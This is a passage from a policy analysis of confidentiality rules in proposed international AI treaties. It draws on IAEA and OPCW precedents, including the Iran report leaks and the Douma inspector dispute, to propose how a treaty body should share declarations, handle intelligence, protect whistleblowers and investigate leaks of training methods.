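| The run's existence, size and dates | Nothing | Everything declared | Nothing by right |
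| Code, data and checkpoints | Nothing | Whatever reaches the Technical Body | Nothing by right |
| Evidence of a violation | Enough to judge it | All of it | Whatever the council considers appropriate |
| How to check the body's work | Its own intelligence; a challenge inspection if a council majority agrees | Its own analysis of the file | Its own intelligence; a challenge inspection if Washington and Beijing both agree |

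Read literally, the later draft would require the Technical Body to pass any checkpoints it received to the United States and China. Either country could then run State A's model on its own chips.

The clause also contradicts other parts of the draft. It bars the Technical Body from filtering what it gives the two powers, but challenge inspectors may pass on only what is relevant to the agreement, and reports on restricted research must protect secrets as far as possible. The drafters should limit the clause to findings and the facts needed to support them, and explicitly exclude code, data and checkpoints.

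Automated monitoring would make the clause more dangerous. If a meter at the ministry sent live readings to the treaty body, the two powers would be entitled to them too. International inspectorates use remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspect each other (Uppsala University, 2026).

### Catching a mistaken or biased treaty body

Under the earlier draft, State B hears nothing if State A's run is lawful. It also hears nothing if the inspectors miss a fraud or can't reach a conclusion, or if the head of the treaty body is protecting State A.

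How much this silence reassures State B depends on how far it trusts the body. Suppose State B thinks there is a 20% chance that State A secretly started from an old model, and that honest inspectors would catch this 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If it hears nothing, it should lower its estimate to about 2%:

(0.2 x 0.1) / (0.2 x 0.1 + 0.8) = 2.4%

Now suppose State B also thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the body would protect State A whatever the inspectors found. A fraud would go unreported 40% of the time, and if the body reported nothing, State B would put the chance of fraud at 9%. If State B's own experts could examine the full file, and they were as good as the inspectors and worked independently of them, a clean result would lower that to 1%. These inputs are invented, but the example shows why a suspicious government would want the file.

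State B can learn something about the run without seeing the file, because both drafts forbid parties to interfere with national technical means, the satellites and other remote sensors that governments use to watch one another. If State B saw the ministry's cluster running hot for 60 days, it would have good reason to doubt a finding that the run was small.

But this protection could prevent State A from guarding its secrets. The drafts ban "deliberate concealment measures" that impede such monitoring, which Scher and colleagues define to include cyber and signals intelligence. A rival might complain that State A's dummy uploads, which hide the dates of its runs, are concealment. The treaty should list the precautions that states may take.

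Members could also test the treaty body by planting errors. An independent auditor would arrange for volunteer governments to submit, say, 20 declarations with known faults, without telling the inspectors which ones. If the inspectors found all 20, State B could be 95% confident that they miss fewer than 14% of similar faults. This is a better test of competence than of honesty, because staff who wanted to protect State A could still report the faults in everyone else's declarations. To test for that bias, State A would have to volunteer some of the faulty declarations itself.

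The earlier draft has another weakness, which would hurt State A more than State B. The body shares nothing until it finds a violation, then informs every party, perhaps more than a hundred governments. To show that a run began from an old model, it might have to distribute details of the parameters. If the body wrongly accused 2% of lawful runs, a ministry that did two runs a year would have a 33% chance of at least one false accusation in ten years. A small panel should therefore confirm a finding before the body circulates any evidence.

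### What a third country risks

Suppose State C is a smaller country that trains its own military models. Under the later draft, both superpowers receive anything it declares, even if one of them is its main adversary, but State C receives neither power's declarations.

The draft says the United States and China receive the information to support verification, but it doesn't forbid other uses. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, may use what they receive only in connection with their treaty rights and obligations. Without such a rule, either country could use State C's declaration to plan a cyberattack, or pass it to State C's neighbour.

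An alliance doesn't remove the risk. If State C were an American ally and had trained its model on American intelligence, its declaration could show China what the United States had collected. The United States might then stop sharing that intelligence, or press State C to leave it out of the declaration.

Scher and colleagues recognise that countries with substantial military or economic resources will join only if the agreement serves their interests. Their draft denies non-members access to AI chips that, if unsupervised, could contribute to superintelligence, so State C has a strong reason to join anyway. But it might then under-report its training runs, which would be worse for everyone than an honest declaration that fewer states could see.

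At a minimum, the treaty should apply one sharing rule to all members and ban the use of declarations for anything but verification. If the two powers refuse to give up their privileged access, State C should at least be able to withhold its most sensitive fields from them and have neutral inspectors check those fields on site.

### Confidential reports that reach the press

The IAEA shares conclusions instead of declarations, but a lot of information still gets out. Its quarterly reports on Iran go to member governments before the Board meets, and journalists often obtain them almost immediately. Reuters' *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material* (2025) quoted a confidential report on 31 May, the day the agency sent it out. The following February, Cyprus Mail's *IAEA report says Iran must allow inspections, points at Isfahan* (2026) described another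 report, which members had received ahead of a meeting the next week.

In late 2020, after Reuters revealed that Iran planned to install more advanced centrifuges underground at Natanz, Iran's ambassador in Vienna, Kazem Gharibabadi, threatened legal action over the leak of a confidential IAEA report. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Vows Legal Action over IAEA Confidential Report Leak*, he objected both to how much detail the IAEA's reports contained and to how the agency distributed them. He held the agency primarily responsible for protecting the reports and said Iran had been objecting for more than two decades.

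The journalists don't say who gave them the reports. It could have been agency staff or an official in any of the governments that received a copy. Many of those governments have a motive to leak. Cyprus Mail noted that Washington could use the February report to support its case that Iran had not been open, at a time when President Trump was threatening military action.

Secrecy is often only temporary. The IAEA's September report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), is now on the agency's website, though its cover is still marked "For official use only". The November report of the same title is on the independent website Iran Watch. The early leaks still matter because they let other governments and the press shape the argument before the Board has discussed the evidence.

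An AI treaty body should assume that anything it sends to every member will reach the press within a day. The version for all members should therefore contain only what State A could accept being published. The body should also attach State A's reply. Iran called the content, tone and scope of the IAEA's May 2025 report "highly objectionable", but the IAEA circulated Iran's comments only after the report had made headlines.

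### Iran's accusations

In June 2025 Iran made the more serious charge that the IAEA had deliberately passed Iranian secrets to Israel. Iran's intelligence ministry said it had obtained a large collection of Israeli documents. According to TASS's *IAEA cooperated with Israel against Iran*, an Iranian intelligence source then told the Fars news agency that the documents showed the IAEA secretly giving Israel confidential letters from Tehran. The report also alleged that the IAEA had given Israel the names of nuclear scientists who were later assassinated.

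The documents that Iranian media published were much weaker than the charge. Iran International described emails in Hebrew and an alleged letter from 2016 in which Merav Zafary-Odiz, then Israel's ambassador to the IAEA, asked to meet Rafael Grossi, who did not become the agency's head until 2019. Another document appears to be a planning memo for a 2020 university panel discussion, according to Ynetnews' *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion*. The Israeli newspaper Israel Hayom saw no concrete evidence in the documents, according to its article *Iranian media claims first leak from documents allegedly stolen from Israel* (2025).

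Israel Hayom is not neutral, but its assessment seems right. Ambassadors routinely ask for meetings, and none of these documents shows that Israel had a confidential Iranian letter. Iran may hold stronger documents that it hasn't published. Grossi gave some support to the claim that Iran had obtained Israeli material. He said the information "seems to refer" to Israel's Soreq research centre, which the IAEA monitors, according to The New Arab's *Information obtained by Iran 'seem to refer' to Israeli nuclear research site*.

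The agency had made its own accusation in its May report, which claimed "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential IAEA documents, according to NDTV's *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation*. Grossi told reporters on 9 June that this dated back a few years and was "not compatible with the spirit of cooperation", as JNS's *IAEA chief* reported. Tehran called the allegation slanderous and unsubstantiated, according to Middle East Online's *Grossi says Iran obtaining IAEA documents is 'bad'*. Grossi spoke the day before the Fars story appeared, and his remarks don't settle whether anyone at the agency had helped Israel.

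Iran's accusations have changed over time. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025. Over the next ten days Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, wrote Grossi four letters, which are reproduced in IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The letters accuse Grossi of inaction and complicity but don't mention passing documents to Israel. In September 2026 Iran told the Board that the agency's failure to protect confidential information had led to leaks that paved the way for sabotage, according to *إيران* (2026) from Al-Alam, part of Iranian state television. Two months later, Eslami told Russia Today that Grossi was passing information to Iran's enemies, as Anadolu Agency's *İran* and Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026) reported.

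The claim about leaks is easier to believe than the claim about deliberate spying. Press accounts of the Board reports could show an attacker which centrifuges Iran planned to install and in which plant. This may have made little difference to Israel and the United States, which had their own intelligence. But State A would suffer the same harm whether State B got a secret from an official or from a treaty body report it was entitled to read.

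To answer false accusations of this kind, the treaty body should keep a list of every government that received each document and let State A inspect the entries about its own files. The list would show whether the body had officially sent any of those files to State B, but it couldn't rule out a leak through a spy or a private conversation.

The documents Iran allegedly collected point to a different danger. If State A could read the inspectors' working papers, it would know which of its claims they doubted and could prepare better answers. The treaty body has to keep some of its assessments from the state it is inspecting, as well as from that state's rivals.

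### Sharing less than the whole file

Between silence and unfiltered access, the treaty body could share its conclusions, a redacted copy, or single fields that another state has challenged.

Conclusions are the safest information to share widely. Every quarter, the body could issue the same statement about each member: "All runs declared by this state complied with the treaty." The statement would be true even if the state had declared no runs, so State B could not tell whether the ministry had trained anything. The body would have to report a violation as soon as the panel confirmed it. If inspectors could not test a claim, the body would have to report that too, which would reveal that a run had taken place.

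If Anyone Builds It's *Article XIII* takes a similar approach to testing models. The treaty body may tell governments which tests it ran and summarize the results for them, but governments get no access to another party's model unless its owner agrees.

State B could compare a redacted copy with its own intelligence. State A could supply the size band, the starting point and the techniques, and leave out the dates. If State B has the chip register and assumes 40% use, it can work out from a band of 10^23 to 3.2 x 10^23 FLOP that the run lasted between 6 and 18 days. That does little harm as long as State B doesn't know when the run began. State A could also require a similar copy from State B in return, which would restore some of the even exchange that START had.

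Opening the file only when another state challenges it would protect State A most of the time, while giving State B a remedy if it had real grounds for suspicion. *Article IX* of the Chemical Weapons Convention has a procedure for clarifying doubts, but a member may have to wait 60 days before taking an unresolved doubt to a special session of all the members, unless it considers the matter urgent. Scher and colleagues give an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to clarify it. Even in five days, State A's cluster could get most of the way to the post-training cap.

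A faster procedure could work like this:

1. State B names the field that it thinks is false and gives its reasons to the treaty body.
2. State A has two days to answer. If the run is still under way, it pauses the chips.
3. If the answer doesn't settle the matter, three experts from other countries examine that field and the evidence for it at the ministry. They check that the record matches the code that State A lodged before the run.
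4. Within a week, they tell State B whether the field was true, false or impossible to verify. State B doesn't see the evidence.

State B might challenge every run to delay the ministry. The treaty could allow State B two challenges a year against the same state, and take one away whenever the experts found that the challenged field was true. That would discourage frivolous challenges, but might also discourage honest ones based on incomplete evidence.

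For State A's run, the methods could fit together as follows:

| Reader | What it receives | When |
|---|---|---|
| Every member | A finding on compliance, with State A's reply if there is a dispute | Each quarter, or at once after a confirmed violation |
| State B, if it offers the same | A redacted declaration without dates | After the run |
| Three experts from other countries | The disputed field and the evidence for it, at the ministry | After a challenge |
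| The United States and China | The same as any other member | The same as any other member |

Washington and Beijing would object to the last row. They could still exchange fuller declarations with each other under a separate agreement, as Washington and Moscow did under START. That agreement would not oblige State C to give either of them a fuller declaration.

### Sending information beyond the members

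If State A broke the treaty and refused to stop, the members might want to take the case to the United Nations. Some governments there might not belong to the treaty, so the treaty body would need rules for releasing the declaration to them.

The OPCW lets its Director-General publish some unclassified material, such as general information that doesn't refer to any particular state, or facts about a state that has agreed to publication. Confidential information may leave the organisation only for a purpose connected with the treaty. The main examples are referring a case to the UN General Assembly and Security Council, and asking the International Court of Justice for an opinion. In outline, the procedure is:

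1. The Director-General drafts a proposal and consults the states concerned. Where possible, staff put the information into a less sensitive form.
2. If the information came from a state or refers to one, the Director-General must obtain its written consent.
3. The Director-General confirms that the recipient can protect the information and makes an arrangement with it for handling the material.
4. The Executive Council or the full conference of members decides whether the recipient needs the information and whether release serves the treaty. If the state has expressly agreed, the release may go ahead without this decision.

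The proposal can attach conditions, such as requiring the recipient to return or destroy the material after a fixed period, or to view it only on a screen during a meeting. State A would probably prefer on-screen viewing, although anyone in the room could still remember a date or a chip count.

The rules forbid a state from withholding consent to avoid its obligations, but they don't specify who decides whether a state has done so, or whether the Executive Council may release the information anyway. If an AI treaty required every state to consent in advance to the release of findings, that consent should also cover sending the Security Council a summary of the evidence once the panel has confirmed a violation.

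Referral may achieve little against the strongest states. The commentary in *Article XI* of If Anyone Builds It suggests that its Executive Council could take recommendations to the United Nations, as the OPCW's can. But if State A were the United States or China, it could veto any sanctions in the Security Council. The other members would have to weigh the publicity from a referral against the risk of exposing more of the file.

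### Intelligence that states give to the treaty body

Governments also give information to the treaty body. Its inspectors may never learn of a hidden cluster unless a government tells them where to look, and that government will usually want to hide how it found out. According to Scher and colleagues, the IAEA demanded a special inspection in North Korea after intelligence reports of undeclared plutonium production. Their draft and *Article X* of If Anyone Builds It both assign a special division of the treaty body to receive and protect such intelligence.

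The later draft undermines this protection with a sharing clause. Suppose State A is one of the two superpowers, and State B has an informant inside one of State A's ministries. State B reports to the Technical Body that the ministry is retraining an old model. The body must pass on everything it receives, so State A sees the report and can start looking for the informant. Another clause lets the body disclose a whistleblower's identity only when strictly necessary, but the draft doesn't specify which clause takes priority. No competent intelligence service would send anything valuable under those terms. Article X of the earlier draft doesn't require unfiltered sharing.

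Originator control would give State B more confidence, because the treaty body could use the tip to plan an inspection without passing it on. State B could also remove clues to the tip's source before sending it, for example by blurring a satellite image or giving a week instead of a date.

An inspection can still expose the source. Suppose the informant reveals that the ministry swapped in an old model halfway through the run. If the inspectors' five random tests include the stretch where the swap happened, State A will know that the odds of picking it by chance were only about 5%. The body could make such a choice less suspicious by letting inspectors choose several stretches on their own judgement in every inspection, with or without a tip.

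Secret evidence is also unfair to an innocent state, which can't expose a forgery it isn't allowed to see. Iran dismissed the IAEA's May 2025 findings as the product of "fabricated Israeli intelligence", according to Ynetnews' *Iran denies IAEA claims of undeclared nuclear activity, blames Israel for ‘sabotage’*. Any state caught cheating could make the same complaint, but State B might really forge a document to get inspectors into a rival's ministry.

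The treaty body should therefore treat intelligence as a reason to inspect, but never as sufficient proof of a violation. It should tell State A which site, period and activity the allegation concerns, without saying who supplied the intelligence. It should base any finding on evidence its own inspectors have collected or confirmed. If State A refuses an inspection, the body can report the refusal without revealing why it asked.

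## Investigating a leak and repairing the damage

Suppose that, six months after the ministry's run, State A learns that a laboratory in State B is using a training method very similar to its own. The method halves the computing power needed for a given result, and the only outsiders who have read it are the treaty body's inspectors. State A will want to know who leaked it, what will happen to them and who will compensate State A for the loss. The OPCW has detailed rules on the first two questions. Their hardest public test came after internal papers about a chemical attack in Syria appeared online in 2019.

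### The OPCW's procedure

OPCW (2019) sets out the procedure in Part IX of its confidentiality policy, which covers two offences. A breach of confidentiality is any unauthorised disclosure, regardless of intent or outcome, such as an inspector emailing State A's start date to the wrong delegation. A handling violation is a failure to follow the rules that creates a clear risk of disclosure, even if nobody sees the information. An inspector who leaves a notebook in a taxi commits a violation even if it comes back unopened, so State A doesn't have to prove that a rival read it for the OPCW's rules to apply.

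A case goes through these steps:

1. **Trigger.** The Director-General must investigate if the facts support a reasonable belief that someone has broken the rules, or if a member state alleges a breach. The state should write down what escaped, when, where and with what likely damage, as far as it can.
2. **Preliminary finding.** The Director-General decides whether the evidence, if true, could prove a violation. If it couldn't, the case can end there. If it could, and a state's interests are affected, the Executive Council learns that an investigation is under way, but gets details only with that state's consent.
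3. **Interim measures.** The Director-General can suspend a suspect, stop their pay or cut off their access to files. Against a government, the Director-General can only propose action to the Executive Council.
4. **Report.** Investigators examine records, interview staff in confidence and may ask governments how they handled what they received. They may not use coercion. After three months without a result, the Director-General owes the parties a progress report. The final report has a full version for the accused and the complaining state, and a version without secrets for any member that asks. If nobody broke the rules, it must clear the accused.
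5. **Discipline.** Serving staff face the usual staff rules. Former staff can receive a written censure, a ban on working for the OPCW again, or the loss of money such as savings in its provident fund.
6. **Waiver of immunity.** OPCW staff are normally immune from prosecution for their official acts. The Director-General can lift the immunity after a serious breach, if investigators have established who was responsible and the breach has caused damage.
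7. **National prosecution.** A member state with jurisdiction should then bring a case.
8. **Action against a state.** A government that seems responsible must help the inquiry, explain how it protected the information and take legal action at home. The Director-General may also ask the Executive Council to act.

The procedure gets weaker as it goes on. The Director-General can suspend an employee in a day, but each government decides for itself whether its law covers the offence. A working group of the Preparatory Commission for the OPCW saw this problem early and recommended asking governments again to study how their courts might act once the Director-General had waived immunity.

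A trial would also risk exposing State A's stolen method further, because the prosecutor would have to show that it was secret and valuable. State A might prefer to let the thief go. An AI treaty should require every member to make such leaks a crime and to let judges hear the evidence in private. The judges could check that the method was State A's by comparing its training program with the code the ministry lodged before the run.

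Governments are even harder to discipline. In April 2018, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, read in public from a confidential laboratory report on the poisoning in England of the former spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter, according to al-bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal's ruling proves them right* (2026). The laboratory had found traces of BZ, an incapacitating drug, and Lavrov suggested that BZ had poisoned the Skripals, rather than the nerve agent Novichok. The OPCW then had to explain that the BZ came from a control sample it had used to check the laboratories' work. After a leak, State A could likewise have to choose between leaving a misleading fragment unanswered and revealing more to correct it.

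### The Confidentiality Commission

A state dissatisfied with the Director-General's report can take the dispute to the Confidentiality Commission. Its 20 members, four from each of the OPCW's five regional groups, serve two-year terms as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. Their expertise may be in military security, law or the chemical industry. Under the OPCW's *Operating Procedures of the Confidentiality Commission* (2013), 14 members make a quorum, and the commission can mediate, establish facts, conciliate or arbitrate.

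The body handling the dispute must first try to reach an agreed settlement. If that fails, it writes a report with non-binding recommendations. Two states can ask it for a binding decision only if both agree, and a state that had just leaked a secret would have little reason to agree.

The OPCW's Confidentiality Commission must tell member states each year how many disputes it has resolved, but there is no publicly known case that it has decided. It still meets, and *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (OPCW, 2025) records its October 2025 meeting. Perhaps few leaks have angered a government enough to bring a case, or perhaps governments prefer to complain in private and see little use in a non-binding report. An AI treaty should give its commission the power to make binding decisions, require it to decide within weeks, and make it practise every year on an invented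 leak. Otherwise, it might have no experience when it has to handle a real one.

The members as a whole don't appear to examine the subject closely either. The OPCW's *Report of the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2025) records that they considered and noted the Director-General's report on how staff handled confidential information in 2024, but lists no speakers under that heading.

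Like the OPCW, the IAEA can discipline its staff and waive their immunity. Its Model Additional Protocol requires procedures for actual and alleged breaches of confidentiality, and the Board approves and periodically reviews those procedures. The agency has no standing commission for secrecy disputes, but under INFCIRC/153 a state can take most disputes about its safeguards agreement to three arbitrators, and international law governs claims for damage that inspections cause. These provisions give an injured state a clearer route to compensation than the OPCW offers, although proving a claim would still be difficult.

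Only the Director-General and the member states can bring a case to the OPCW's commission, not an employee who thinks the organisation is misusing its secrecy rules. The Douma dispute therefore went to an employment tribunal.

### The Douma leaks

On 7 April 2018, more than 40 people died in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus that pro-government forces were besieging. A week later the United States, Britain and France fired missiles at Syrian government targets, as Reuters recounted. The OPCW sent a fact-finding mission to determine whether anyone had used a chemical weapon, but not who. The mission's final report, on 1 March 2019, found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used one, and that the chemical was probably chlorine.

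Two inspectors disagreed with how the OPCW reached this result. Ian Henderson had helped the mission from its command post in Damascus. He argued that two gas cylinders found in Douma had more likely been put there by hand than dropped from the air, which would suggest that rebels had staged the attack. Brendan Whelan, a chemist who wrote most of the first draft of the mission's interim report, objected that the final report left out the opinion of German toxicologists the OPCW had consulted.

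Henderson's assessment appeared in mid-May 2019 on the website of the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media, which disputed the official account. The document was marked "do not circulate", according to al-bab's *OPCW chief speaks about the Douma leaked document* (2019). Fernando Arias, then Director-General, told member states he had authorised an investigation once further evidence showed that the document had left the proper channels, SABC News reported.

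According to the OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020), Arias put his deputy in charge of the investigation, with two investigators from outside the organisation. Between July 2019 and February 2020 they interviewed 29 people and examined emails and other records. The report, which contains their findings, calls Henderson Inspector A and Whelan Inspector B.

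According to the investigators, Henderson engaged university professors to study the cylinders even though the mission's leader had told him not to contact outsiders, and he led the professors to believe that the OPCW had hired them. He met them abroad while on leave, wrote to them from a personal Gmail account and gave them a USB drive that he said held only public material. The investigators found HIGHLY PROTECTED files on it. He also showed his assessment to at least seven colleagues who had no need to see it, and refused to name them.

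Whelan had left the OPCW in August 2018, but the investigators found that he kept approaching its staff, including some who had no need to know, to discuss HIGHLY PROTECTED information about Douma. As late as August 2019, he was trying to persuade staff to join his challenge to the final report.

The report called the breaches deliberate, premeditated and serious. But the investigators could not show that either man had sent the document to the website, the leak that had started the inquiry. At least ten people had seen some version of it, counting Henderson, his seven colleagues and the professors. Neither inspector cooperated, and both had already left the OPCW. The organisation responded with compulsory training, a yearly statement from each employee acknowledging the secrecy rules, and a review that compared those rules with practice at six other international organisations.

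More papers came out during the inquiry. In October 2019 Whelan, under the name "Alex", presented documents to a sympathetic panel in Brussels arranged by the Courage Foundation, a group close to WikiLeaks. WikiLeaks published ten documents from late November onwards. The inquiry's report mentions neither event, although al-bab, a website strongly critical of both inspectors, considers the Brussels meeting a flagrant breach.

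### What each side argued

Whelan (2026) describes his own unsuccessful attempt to use the proper channels. He wrote to Director-General Arias in March and April 2019 and offered to fly to the Netherlands to meet him. Arias's chief of cabinet, who had been France's representative to the OPCW when France joined the missile strikes, would consider a meeting only after seeing another letter. Arias replied in June without addressing the substance, and reminded Whelan of his secrecy agreement.

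In August Whelan emailed two scientists who had met the toxicologists with him. They passed the email to the chief of cabinet, who told them that Arias's instructions were to "not engage with this person". Whelan says he learned the same day that he was a suspect in the leak. He discovered the instruction only because the OPCW later submitted it as evidence against him.

In a video statement to an informal meeting of the UN Security Council in January 2020, Henderson said that the final report reversed what the team had understood during and after its visits to Douma.

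Russia and Syria used the dispute to attack the OPCW's findings. On 26 April 2019, more than two weeks before the leak, Russia had sent the OPCW a letter whose arguments about the cylinders were strikingly similar to Henderson's, and al-bab suspects that Russia had already seen his assessment. Russia and its allies threatened to block the OPCW's next budget, according to Dawn's *Chemical warfare watchdog hits back at Syria report doubters*. Syria later proposed an open debate on Douma, but only Russia, China, Iran, Venezuela, Belarus and Nicaragua supported it, according to al-bab.

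Arias stood by the report. He told members that the two men could not accept that the evidence did not support their views, and that they were not whistleblowers. The OPCW argued that neither knew enough to judge. Most of the analysis took place in the mission's last seven months, after Henderson had stopped helping and Whelan had left. Three outside experts in mechanical engineering, ballistics and metallurgy worked on the case during those months. Whelan had also confirmed in writing that he and his fellow drafters agreed with the interim report.

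### The tribunal's ruling

The OPCW censured Whelan and banned him for life from working for it. He appealed to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, a UN agency. The tribunal hears employment cases against many international bodies, whose staff usually cannot sue them in national courts. It ruled in his favour in late 2025, in Judgment No. 5122.

Almassian reports in *Whistleblower Vindicated* that the tribunal set aside the OPCW's disciplinary decisions of 2020 and 2022 because the organisation had not properly informed Whelan of the charges and had denied him due process. Whelan had asked for 350,000 euros, and the tribunal awarded him 20,000 in damages and 2,000 in costs. He says that the OPCW had told him he was suspected of the leak to the website, but that its report found too little evidence of this and instead faulted him for his talks with staff.

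Whelan's supporters, Almassian among them, present the ruling as vindication. He won on procedure, which matters, but the tribunal did not examine whether anyone had used chlorine in Douma. The dispute contains several questions that both sides tend to run together:

| Question | Who has examined it | Answer so far |
|---|---|---|
| Did Henderson disclose secrets without permission? | The OPCW's inquiry | Yes |
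| Did Whelan? | The OPCW's inquiry | Yes, but the tribunal set aside the sanctions that followed |
| Who sent the assessment to the website? | The OPCW's inquiry | Unknown |
| Did the OPCW discipline Whelan fairly? | The tribunal | No |
| Did a chemical attack take place? | Two OPCW teams | Yes |
| Should the final report have mentioned the toxicologists? | No independent body | Unresolved |

The second OPCW team did have the power to name culprits. In 2023, after nearly two years' work, it concluded that at least one Syrian military helicopter had dropped the cylinders, killing 43 people, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*. The team consulted another toxicologist, who thought the victims' symptoms were broadly consistent with very high concentrations of chlorine.

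The leaked papers don't support the strongest accusations. al-bab's *Leaked OPCW documents* (2019) argues that the papers disprove the claim that officials doctored the draft. Whelan's own draft listed an incident unrelated to chemicals as one possible explanation for the deaths, and did not rule out a chemical attack.

The complaint about the toxicologists is better founded. Transcend's *'Highly Protected'* (2026), which reprints an article by Whelan's ally Aaron Maté, quotes the OPCW's submission to the tribunal, in which the organisation confirmed that it had left the toxicologists' information out of the public report. The omission does not make the report's conclusion wrong, since investigators may have good reasons to prefer later evidence. But the OPCW could have published a sentence or two saying that it had consulted these experts and explaining why it reached a different view. Its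 silence let people who denied the attack claim that it was hiding the truth.

### When secrecy stops staff from reporting wrongdoing

There are good reasons to punish leaks like these. Witnesses in Douma spoke on the understanding that they would stay anonymous, and some could have died if their names had come out. An inspector who has seen a third of the evidence may also be sincerely wrong about what it shows. If every dissenter could publish, governments would stop giving the OPCW anything sensitive.

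But the rules gave Whelan no safe way to raise a concern, even a correct one. According to Transcend, the OPCW's case against him included the two letters he had sent to Arias, because they contained HIGHLY PROTECTED information. A former employee could therefore get into trouble for telling the organisation's head something the organisation already knew. Arias also received the complaint, opened the investigation and decided the punishment, and even a scrupulous official would struggle to look impartial in all those roles.

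International tribunals don't reliably protect whistleblowers either. In February 2025 the tribunal that later ruled for Whelan dismissed Francesco Zambon's claim that the World Health Organization had retaliated against him, according to Whistleblowing International Network's *CSOs Release Statement on Dr Zambon Tribunal Result* (2025). The WHO's own appeal board had considered him most likely entitled to whistleblower protection, according to the network's *Public Statement on ILOAT Judgement in the case of Dr Franscesco Zambon*. In *Ernest Edward Hunt v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2025), the United Nations Appeals Tribunal upheld the UN's decision to dismiss a pension-fund officer partly for leaking to the media. Whelan waited almost six years for his ruling, so an inspector at State A's ministry could expect no timely help from a court.

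The draft AI agreement by Scher and colleagues protects informants much more strongly. It covers employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and researchers, along with relatives and associates whom the disclosure puts at risk. Governments may not sack, threaten, prosecute or imprison them, and mistreating an informant violates the agreement. The treaty body must offer a secure reporting channel that people can use anonymously, and member states must offer asylum and safe travel documents.

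The drafters added this because the IAEA's rules encourage reporting but do not protect informants from retaliation by their own governments. Two American laws provide precedent for the offer of asylum. One from 1949 let in up to 100 defectors a year with their families, and one from 1992 offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. Scher and colleagues also considered paying informants, but noted that governments might see this as bribing their citizens to defect.

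These protections are designed for someone like an engineer in State A who knows that the ministry started from an old model. They fit a case like Whelan's badly. The draft protects people who report violations of the agreement or activities that risk human extinction, whereas Whelan complained that an inspectorate had found a violation on poor evidence. An inspector who thought the treaty body was about to accuse State A wrongly might have no protection, even though the draft allows states to respond to a violation with sabotage or even military force. The protection should extend to reports of serious misconduct by the treaty body, including false accusations and suppressed evidence.

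### A channel for classified evidence

The draft's channel also needs rules for secrets, because an informant who uploads the ministry's code to prove a point has leaked it. A safer channel would let the person identify the evidence without moving it. It could work like this:

1. The members, not the Director-General, appoint a reporting officer, who has advance permission to hear about any file the treaty body may inspect. Speaking to this officer is never a breach.
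2. The informant describes the problem and names the file, page or checkpoint that shows it. The evidence stays in the sealed cabinet at the ministry or on the treaty body's system.
3. Within three days, the officer decides whether the claim is serious enough to investigate. If it concerns a run that is still under way, the officer can ask for a pause.
4. Three experts who had no part in the original inspection read the evidence where it is. They hear the informant and the officials whom the complaint concerns.
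5. Within two weeks they find the claim supported, unsupported or impossible to settle. Every member receives that result, and the informant receives the reasons that they have clearance to read.
6. If the deadline passes without an answer, the informant may go to the head of the confidentiality commission, but not to the press or to a rival government.

Former staff should be able to use the channel for as long as they have to keep the secrets. The treaty body should also let inspectors attach a short dissent to any finding, classified if necessary, so that a disagreement is recorded before anyone feels driven to leak it.

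With a channel like this, outside experts could have compared the German toxicologists' opinion with the later evidence in 2019, without exposing any witness. They might well have backed the OPCW. Whelan or Henderson might have rejected their conclusion and leaked anyway, but the organisation could have pointed to an independent review instead of asking the public to trust it.

State B could also abuse the channel by recruiting an inspector to make false reports that keep State A's chips idle. The officer should therefore be able to pause a run only once, for no more than five days, unless the experts find evidence for the claim. An inspector should lose their job for a deliberate lie but face no penalty for an honest mistake.

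### Finding out whether State A's method leaked

State A's first difficulty is that the similarity may be a coincidence. Suppose there was a 2% chance that someone would leak the method within six months, and a one-in-three chance that State B's engineers would discover it for themselves in that time. If a leak would certainly have led State B to use it, the chance that a leak has occurred is:

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 x 0.33) = 6%

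These inputs are invented, but they show why a matching method is weak evidence of a leak in a field where people often have the same idea at about the same time. Matching details are much stronger evidence. Programmers make many arbitrary choices that don't affect the result, such as the order of a list or the last digit of a setting. If State B's program shares three such choices, each with a one-in-ten chance of matching by accident, the probability of a leak rises to about 98%. State A could plant a few such details in its program before lodging the code for it. The inspectors would all see the same program, so the planted details would show that it had leaked but not who had leaked it.

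Someone then has to examine State B's program, which is as secret as State A's. The treaty body's inspectors may already have read it, and one of them may be the first to notice the resemblance. That inspector can't tell State A without breaking State B's confidence, and should instead report the resemblance to the breach investigators. The investigators could run software at State B's laboratory that checks only for the planted details. State A would learn whether there was a case to investigate but nothing else about State B's program.

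The investigators also need to search the ministry. If 40 of its engineers and three inspectors know the method, and all 43 are equally likely to have leaked it, there is a 93% chance that the leak came from State A's side. The ministry won't welcome questions from foreigners about its staff, but if it refuses to answer, the investigators should say that they couldn't determine the source, and State A should receive no compensation.

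The three inspectors should immediately lose access to State A's files but keep their pay. The OPCW's rules allow it to stop a suspect's pay before it has proved anything, which is hard to justify while a coincidence remains possible. Investigators should also give each suspect a written list of charges, and a new one if the charges change. A ruling like Whelan's would hurt State A as well as the treaty body, because it could overturn, years later, the only official finding that somebody had betrayed State A's secret.

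### Repairing the damage

Dismissing or even imprisoning the culprit might deter other inspectors, but State B's engineers would still know how to train models with half the computing power. They could repeat State A's 17-day run on the same number of chips in under nine days. They could also stay just below the ban at 10^24 FLOP and get results that used to require almost 2 x 10^24. A leaked method therefore weakens the treaty's limits for everyone, and if it spreads widely, the treaty body may have to lower them.

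The drafters' list of approved techniques offers a partial remedy. If State B stole the method, the treaty body could refuse for two years (the default secrecy period for techniques) to approve runs that use it. Inspectors read the code before each declared run, so they could enforce this at registered sites but not at hidden ones. State B would also object if it had already been working on the same idea.

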